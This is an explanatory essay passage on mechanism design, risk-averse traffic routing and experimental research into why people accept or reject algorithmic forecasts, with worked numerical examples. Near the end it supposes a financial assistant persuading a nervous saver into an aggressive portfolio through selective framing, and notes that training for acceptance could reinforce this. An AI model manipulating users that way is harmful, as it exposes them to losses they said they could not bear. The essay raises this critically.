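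Exchanges among owners have a similar problem. In top trading cycles, each person points to the house she likes best, and the program carries out any trade that forms a closed loop, then repeats with whoever is left. Li proves that with three or more people this rule has no obviously strategy-proof version. Suppose the owner of house A must say first whether she prefers B or C. If she prefers B and says so, the other two may swap houses and leave her with A, when she might have gotten C by saying C. Letting people pick in turn would be simpler, but someone who picks last could end up with a worse house than the one she brought, so she might refuse to take part.

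Simplicity can also be bad for the organiser. Li cites a 2024 paper by two other economists, Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak, which shows that an organiser may profit from confusing unsophisticated participants with a complex mechanism. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to avoid simple rules, even when they would serve its users better.

### Fairness for someone with two aims

People's limited ability to calculate also affects whether an allocation can be both fair and efficient. People who cannot work out how to trade off one aim against another have no single ranking of their options. A designer then has to decide whether a fair allocation must satisfy each of their aims separately.

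Suppose a program divides three morning and three evening sessions at a shared workshop among three people. Dana wants mornings for her business and evenings to teach her daughter, and cannot say how many evenings a morning is worth. Eli values a morning twice as much as an evening, and Fay the reverse. The program must avoid envy, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share, and it applies this test to each of Dana's aims.

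Dana must then have at least as many mornings and at least as many evenings as Eli, and likewise for Fay. But Eli envies Dana if she has more of one kind of session than he does and at least as many of the other. The same is true of Fay. Everyone must therefore get one morning and one evening. This is inefficient, because Eli and Fay would both gain if Eli swapped his evening for Fay's morning, and Dana would lose nothing. After the swap, however, Eli has more mornings than Dana and Fay has more evenings, so Dana envies Eli on one aim and Fay on the other. No allocation is both efficient and free of this envy.

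If Dana valued both kinds of session equally, the swap would cause no envy, since everyone would have two sessions. The conflict arises only because she has no exchange rate between the two kinds. One solution is to guarantee each of her aims an equal share, here one session in three, without comparing her with others. Another is to require only that some reasonable weighting of her aims leaves her envying no one. Both permit the swap, which raises the value of Eli's and Fay's sessions by a third. If Dana hasn't had time to work out an exchange rate, the program could also help her find one.

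### The price of risk aversion on the roads

Drivers' caution can make everyone slower. Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2014) measure this effect in *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing*. They assume drivers rank routes by the mean-variance measure, average travel time + γ × variance, where γ measures risk aversion. A driver with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) ranks routes this way if delays are normally distributed, with γ equal to half her coefficient of absolute risk aversion, α.

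Suppose 3,000 drivers travel between two towns joined by two roads. The steady road takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it and has no random delays. The variable road takes 20 minutes on average, no matter how many drivers use it, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes (a variance of 100).

1. Risk-neutral drivers spread out until both roads average the same time. This happens when 2,000 take the steady road, and everyone averages 20 minutes.
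2. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the variable road has a score of 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 30. Drivers keep moving to the steady road until it also takes 30 minutes, which happens when all 3,000 use it.
3. Average travel time is now 30 minutes, 1.5 times as long as before.

The outcome is worse even by the drivers' own cautious standard. If 1,000 of them had stayed on the variable road, they would still have scored 30, and the other 2,000 would have scored 20. But no driver on the variable road would choose to stay there, because she could improve her score by switching.

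The price of risk aversion is the largest possible ratio of total average travel time with cautious drivers to the total with risk-neutral ones. As Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2018), in *Risk-Averse Selfish Routing*, show, it is at most

1 + γκη

- κ is the largest ratio of variance to average travel time on any road when drivers are cautious. In the example it is 100/20, or 5 minutes.
- η depends on the layout of the network. To find it, trace a path from start to finish, going forwards along roads that caution leaves with the same or less traffic and backwards along roads where it adds traffic. The number of separate forward stretches is η.

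In the example, the path consists only of the variable road, so η is 1 and the bound is 1 + 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 1.5. The two roads reach this bound exactly.

A cross-link can make the loss larger. Suppose two routes each consist of a short steady road and a longer variable one. Each variable road takes 10 minutes on average, with a variance of 10. Each short road takes 1 minute with half the traffic and 2 with all of it. A steady 9-minute link joins the two short roads. Risk-neutral drivers split between the two routes and take 11 minutes. With γ at 0.1, cautious drivers all take the link to avoid the variable roads, and their trip takes 2 + 9 + 2 = 13 minutes. Since κ is 1 minute and η is 2, the bound is 1.2, and the actual ratio is 1.18.

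In larger networks, η can be as high as half the number of junctions. With 1,000 junctions and γκ = 0.5, the bound is 251, which is useless as a guide to real traffic. *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing* (Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2015) gives another bound, (4/3)(1 + γκ), for roads where delay rises linearly with traffic. This bound is 2 for the same γκ, whatever the size of the network. Both bounds describe worst cases rather than estimates for any city. They also assume that all drivers make the same journey, are equally cautious and face independent delays on different roads.

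### Changing the roads or the cars

A planner can reduce the loss without persuading anyone to take more risk. If better management halves the variable road's variance from 100 to 50, its score falls to 25. Drivers then switch away from the steady road until it takes 25 minutes, and the overall average travel time falls from 30 minutes to about 24.

Planners could also exploit caution. *Improving Selfish Routing for Risk-Averse Players* (Fotakis, Kalimeris and Lianeas, 2019) studies how small random changes to delays could steer cautious drivers away from congested roads without changing the average delay at a given level of traffic. Suppose the second road always takes 30 minutes. All 3,000 drivers then choose the first road, which also takes 30 minutes. If the planner adds random delays with a variance of 150 to the first road, half the drivers leave it and the average travel time falls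 to 22.5 minutes. The planner can report a large improvement, but every driver still has a cautious score of 30, so the drivers are no better off by their own standard.

Automated cars give planners a more direct way to change traffic, but they may also coordinate for their own passengers' benefit. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) gives an example with two routes and 15 vehicles, ten of them automated. No vehicle would gain by switching routes alone, but three of the automated ones would arrive sooner if they switched together. A forecast based only on individual drivers' choices would miss this joint switch.

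*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) instead studies automated cars that minimise everyone's total cost while human drivers minimise their own travel time. If costs are convex, the result is the same whether each car chooses for itself or a planner directs them all. The paper's human drivers are not risk averse, but altruistic cars would also help in the original two-road example. If 1,000 of the 3,000 cars were altruistic, they would all take the variable road and the average would return to 20 minutes, but their passengers would bear all the unpredictability. A passenger as cautious as the other drivers would prefer a car that took the steady road, so the manufacturer might struggle to sell the altruistic one.

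## What makes people accept or reject algorithmic decisions

In many forecasting experiments, people abandon an accurate algorithm because they have seen it make mistakes, and in some they prefer an erratic forecaster to a steady one. These results give little support to the idea that people generally reject algorithms because the algorithms don't account for their attitudes to risk, or that a more cautious system would win more users. A cautious passenger may still refuse an altruistic car because it exposes her to delays she would rather avoid.

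### After people see an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people earned money for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read real students' applications and predicted how successful each student had been, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

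1. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw their errors. Others saw the model's forecasts and errors, and the rest saw both or neither.
2. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.
3. Each of those ten forecasts earned $1 if it came within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by 27. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

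The result held when 1,036 people online predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, even though their errors were nearly twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allow the comparison, even these people chose the model significantly less often than those who had never seen it perform. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride is not the whole explanation.

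Participants in the first experiment also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Practice round | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Saw neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Saw own errors | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Saw the model's errors | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Saw both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

The model's errors lowered participants' confidence in it by about half a point, to the same level as their confidence in themselves. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

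Risk aversion could explain these choices only if it were extreme. Earnings from the model varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of $1.17 against $1.04. To give up 40 cents to avoid that extra variation, someone with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would need an α of nearly 3 per dollar. Such a person would sell a 50% chance of winning $100 for about 25 cents. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes, which would be a good reason to prefer a person for a long job but could not matter in the ten paid forecasts, because nobody got feedback during them.

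### A little control restores use

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of three experiments, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had scored on a mathematics test. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them at all. A second could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts entirely. The fourth group saw the model's forecasts and used them as much as they liked.

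People were much more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts, and they earned more as a result. In the second experiment, how much they could change the forecasts made little difference. In the third, those who could make changes were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more willing to use it again.

People often make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they adjust them, but limiting the size of each adjustment limits the added error. If people can change a forecast by at most 10 percentiles, it can end up at most 10 percentiles further from the truth than the model's forecast was. The model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, so the average error after adjustment cannot exceed 27.5.

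People want control over human forecasts as well as algorithmic ones. In a supplementary experiment, they also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) list a desire for agency among several causes of the aversion.

This complicates any test of whether people want a system to share their attitude to risk. Suppose an investment assistant gains users after its developer adds a slider for caution. They may like the portfolios it now picks, or just like having a slider. To tell which, the developer would have to give another group a slider that controls something unrelated to risk.

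### When people prefer the algorithm

People do not start out hostile to algorithms. Most participants in the 2015 experiments who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model over their own judgement. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Researchers usually measure how closely people follow advice by how far they move their estimates towards it. Someone who first guesses 60, hears 80 and settles on 70 has moved half the way.

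The two results are compatible, because people can give an algorithm's advice extra weight at first and still drop the algorithm after watching it fail. People who move their own estimates only part of the way towards the advice also stay in control, whereas participants in the 2015 experiments had to hand over all ten forecasts.

The size of the errors also matters. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants choosing between an AI and a human forecaster learned the previous error of one of them. The paper reports that the aversion disappeared as the AI's stated error became smaller or the human's became larger. Publishing a sufficiently accurate system's record therefore need not make people reject it.

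*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, finds a small average aversion to AI (−0.21 standard deviations). If responses follow a bell curve, a random person's response to the AI is more favourable than another's response to the alternative about 44% of the time. Responses were most negative towards robots and in areas such as transport and public safety, and less negative in business and management. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost vanished in the most recent years.

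*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task needs no personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), data from 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants support this. For example, patients may prefer a doctor to a more accurate skin-cancer detector because they feel their circumstances are unique. A third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, covers more than 119,000 people and also lists capability among the characteristics that affect acceptance.

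These reviews disagree about whether people prefer physical machines to intangible algorithms. MIT Sloan reports that people were more favourable to physical machines, such as restaurant robots, while *Not all AI is created equal* finds the reverse. The two may have categorised machines differently, since people have different worries about a robot that serves food and one that drives a car. MIT Sloan also reports that people favoured AI more in what they said than in what they did, so developers should be wary of relying on questionnaires.

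People's demand for personal treatment is the best indirect evidence that their attitudes to risk affect whether they accept algorithmic decisions. An adviser that asks a client how much she fears losses treats her as an individual, which may make her trust it more. But remembering her children's names would also make it seem more personal, so the finding does not show that matching her caution itself increases trust.

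Billions of people use tools such as ChatGPT, which suggests that people are not averse to algorithms in general. But many of these users are asking for help with a task and can ignore the answer, which makes it much easier to accept than an algorithm's decision about a loan or a treatment.

### A chance of being exactly right

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti offered a different explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), based on nine experiments with 4,820 people. They argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. The consequences are easiest to see with numbers:

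1. Suppose that a person's annoyance at a forecast is the square root of its error. An error of 4 then causes an annoyance of 2, and an error of 16 causes only twice as much.
2. An algorithm is always off by 4, so using it always causes an annoyance of 2.
3. A human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 12 the other half. Her average error is 6, but the average annoyance is half of √12, or about 1.7.
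4. The person therefore chooses the human, who is both less accurate on average and less predictable.

This is risk-seeking behaviour. In prospect theory, the value curve for losses also flattens as they grow. Here a perfect forecast is the reference point, and every error counts as a loss.

The theory also predicts that people will resist algorithms most where outcomes are hardest to predict. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 1 in an easy task, and a person expects to be off by 3 unless she is exactly right. Under the square-root rule, she must believe she has more than a 42% chance of a perfect forecast to prefer her own. In a harder task, where the algorithm is off by 21 and she expects to be off by 23, she only needs to believe she has about a 4.5% chance, because errors of 21 and 23 feel almost equally bad.

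Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which participants could rely on an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. They turned to their own forecasts more often as the task became less predictable, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. In another experiment, people paid more for a model with a higher chance of perfection than for models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

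Dietvorst (2025) adds 16 studies in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*. In one, people rated how happy they would be with forecasts that missed by zero to five units. The first unit of error lowered their rating by 2.3 points on a nine-point scale, and no later unit lowered it by more than 0.95. In three others, about 500 people each watched two models make practice forecasts, then picked one to determine their bonus.

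| Errors of model 1 | Errors of model 2 | Chose model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None in 8 of 9 forecasts, 9 in the other | 1 in 8 of 9 forecasts, 8 in the other | 87% |
| None in 6 of 9 forecasts, 3 to 11 in the rest | Between 1 and 7 in every forecast | 87% |
| None in 2 of 10 forecasts, 4 or 8 in the rest | 1 in every forecast | 8% |

The two models paid the same on average in the first and third comparisons. In the second, the bonus depended on squared error, so model 1 paid about $1.01 on average and model 2 about $1.07. Most people gave up the extra 6 cents for a better chance of being exactly right. But in the third comparison, hardly anyone accepted frequent large errors for an occasional perfect forecast. The square-root rule predicts the majority's choice in all three.

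Confusion does not seem to be the cause. In two studies, people saw a distribution of past outcomes and predicted the next one. Those who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict the most common outcome, which gives the best chance of being exactly right.

The earlier research fits this account less well. In the 2015 airline experiment, participants in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among people who held that belief, seeing the model err still reduced use of it from 63% to 55%. A hope of perfection cannot explain why those who rejected the model preferred a forecaster they thought less likely to be perfect. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded at the time that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a human's.

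Dietvorst also suggests that people compare an algorithm with a target instead of with themselves. Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which people learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal and then stuck with human forecasts, even though they expected the algorithm to do better. Suppose the goal is an error of at most 5, the algorithm is always off by 6, and a person is off by 3 or 15 equally often. The person meets the goal half the time and the algorithm never does, so someone who cares only about the goal chooses the person. Under the square-root rule, the algorithm is the better choice because its average annoyance is 2.4, compared with 2.8 for the person. If people do compare algorithms with a target, a developer could help by stating how often people meet the same goal.

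### Would a more cautious algorithm win more users?

One of Dietvorst's 2025 experiments tested this idea directly by changing how much an algorithm's results varied while keeping its average performance the same. Over 20 practice rounds, 501 people predicted the output of an imaginary number machine. They then chose between their own forecast and the algorithm's for a final paid round. The algorithm was always off by 1 for half of them, and equally likely to be exactly right or off by 2 for the others.

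Each unit of error cost 10 cents, so the steady model always earned 90 cents, while the erratic one earned $1.00 or 80 cents. The erratic model was chosen by 51% of people and the steady one by 36%, although a risk-averse person should find the steady model at least slightly more attractive. Both models were much more accurate than the participants, who missed by 1.77 on average during practice, so making the model less predictable raised its use and therefore the participants' earnings.

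This is good evidence against assuming that caution brings acceptance, but the stakes were tiny. For someone with CARA and an α of 0.01 per dollar, the risk premium on an even chance of winning or losing 10 cents is about five-thousandths of a cent, so risk aversion barely counted against a preference for being right. That preference might not hold if the erratic model could lose a retiree half her savings or miss a tumour. Dietvorst says it is unclear how people combine a taste for risk in forecasts with an aversion to it in money.

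A traveller can prefer a forecast that is usually exactly right and still be averse to risk. Suppose route R takes 25 minutes on nine trips in ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, when there is a jam. A program that minimises squared error will predict the average, 28.5 minutes, which is never correct. Most people would probably prefer to hear 25 minutes, which usually is. But if the traveller has a flight to catch, she will want to leave early enough for the jam or take a steady 30-minute route. An assistant could tell her the likely time and still plan for the bad case. A designer who saw only that she liked the 25-minute forecast might wrongly conclude that she enjoys risk.

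In the cup-stacking experiment by Kwon and colleagues, people preferred working with a robot whose model of them allowed for caution, which gives the idea more support. That robot was better at predicting what its partner would do, but it did not take fewer risks on the partner's behalf, so people's preference for it is little evidence of how cautious an adviser should be.

A fairness rule needs the same kind of test, because someone may choose a rule in a veil-of-ignorance experiment but avoid a service that follows it. A home-care provider could use the unequal rule A in some districts and the equal rule B in others, and compare how many clients stayed. It would have to count the villagers separately, because nine in ten clients get more care under rule A and may be content with it.

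### Self-driving cars

Surveys have generally found that people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Diminishing sensitivity to error explains this poorly. Chicago Booth suggests that people may delay using self-driving cars because they think a human driver is more likely to make a perfect decision. But if a perfect trip is one without a crash, the safer car is more likely to achieve one and also performs better on average. The explanation works only if people judge individual manoeuvres, such as a clumsy merge, and care less about crashes.

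People can reasonably want a self-driving car to be safer than the average driver, even if they have no special fear of machines. Suppose that a tenth of drivers cause 40% of crashes because they drink or speed. The other drivers then crash at two-thirds of the average rate. A careful driver would increase her own risk by switching to a self-driving car that is only 20% safer than average. To break even, she would need one that is 1.5 times as safe as average.

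The calculation changes when a regulator decides for everyone. If a country has 10,000 road deaths a year and cars that are 20% safer take over half of all driving, spread evenly across drivers, about 1,000 fewer people die each year. A rule that banned those cars until every careful driver wanted one would prevent that reduction in deaths. A careful driver can reasonably decline the car, but her reason for declining does not justify banning it for everyone.

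People's views of self-driving cars also depend on whether they imagine themselves as passengers. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published surveys about crashes in which a car must sacrifice either its passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. Respondents approved of cars that minimise total deaths and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

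Suppose such a crash involves one passenger and ten pedestrians. Someone equally likely to be any of the eleven would have a 1-in-11 chance of dying if the car minimised deaths and a 10-in-11 chance if it protected the passenger. But a buyer knows she will be the passenger. If everyone buys a car that protects its passenger, everyone faces more danger when walking.

Critics doubt that these dilemmas should guide design at all. *A Cloudy Future*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes researchers who point out that driving instructors do not teach learners whom to kill. They argue that such situations are unlikely, hard to detect and hard to control, and that planning for them would distract from the aim of harming as few people as possible. This is a strong objection to programming cars around the survey answers, but a weaker one to using those answers to forecast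 sales, because a dilemma can put off buyers who will never face it.

### How acceptance can mislead a designer

A company can gain acceptance for a system by hiding its errors. In the airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only six perfectly. Many would have relied on the model, but their trust depended on greatly overestimating its accuracy.

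Giving people slight control over a model's forecasts can have a similar effect. In experiments, people who could modify the forecasts became more likely to think the model superior, even though their changes did not improve it. The extra trust helped them because the model forecast better than they did. But a company with a poor model could also let users make small adjustments, and so attract people who would be better off without the model.

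How a system is described may also affect whether people accept it. *Not all AI is created equal* finds that responses differ between "robots", "AI assistants" and "algorithms", although studies that use different labels often describe different machines too. Dietvorst suggests, but has not tested, that people may expect a system that learns to have a better chance of near-perfect forecasts than a fixed system with the same record. If so, a developer could win users by advertising that its product learns, even if it has not learned anything yet.

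The effect of familiarity is harder to interpret. Aversion to algorithmic decisions has declined over the years, but the trend alone doesn't show whether systems have improved, people understand them better, or people have stopped noticing what used to worry them.

Persuasion can lead people to accept a decision regardless of its quality. A financial assistant could convince a nervous saver that an aggressive portfolio is safe by describing its average return warmly and its worst year briefly. She would accept the portfolio and remain exposed to a loss she had said she could not bear. Training an assistant to maximise acceptance could reinforce this behaviour, since changing the saver's mind may be easier than finding a better portfolio.

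Before asking people whether they would use a system, a designer can guard against some of these errors by showing them its full record next to that of the human alternative, including who bears the worst results. Even then, a refusal does not prove that the system is bad. In a 2015 study, many people who had watched a model outperform them in practice rounds still chose their own forecasts, and earned less.
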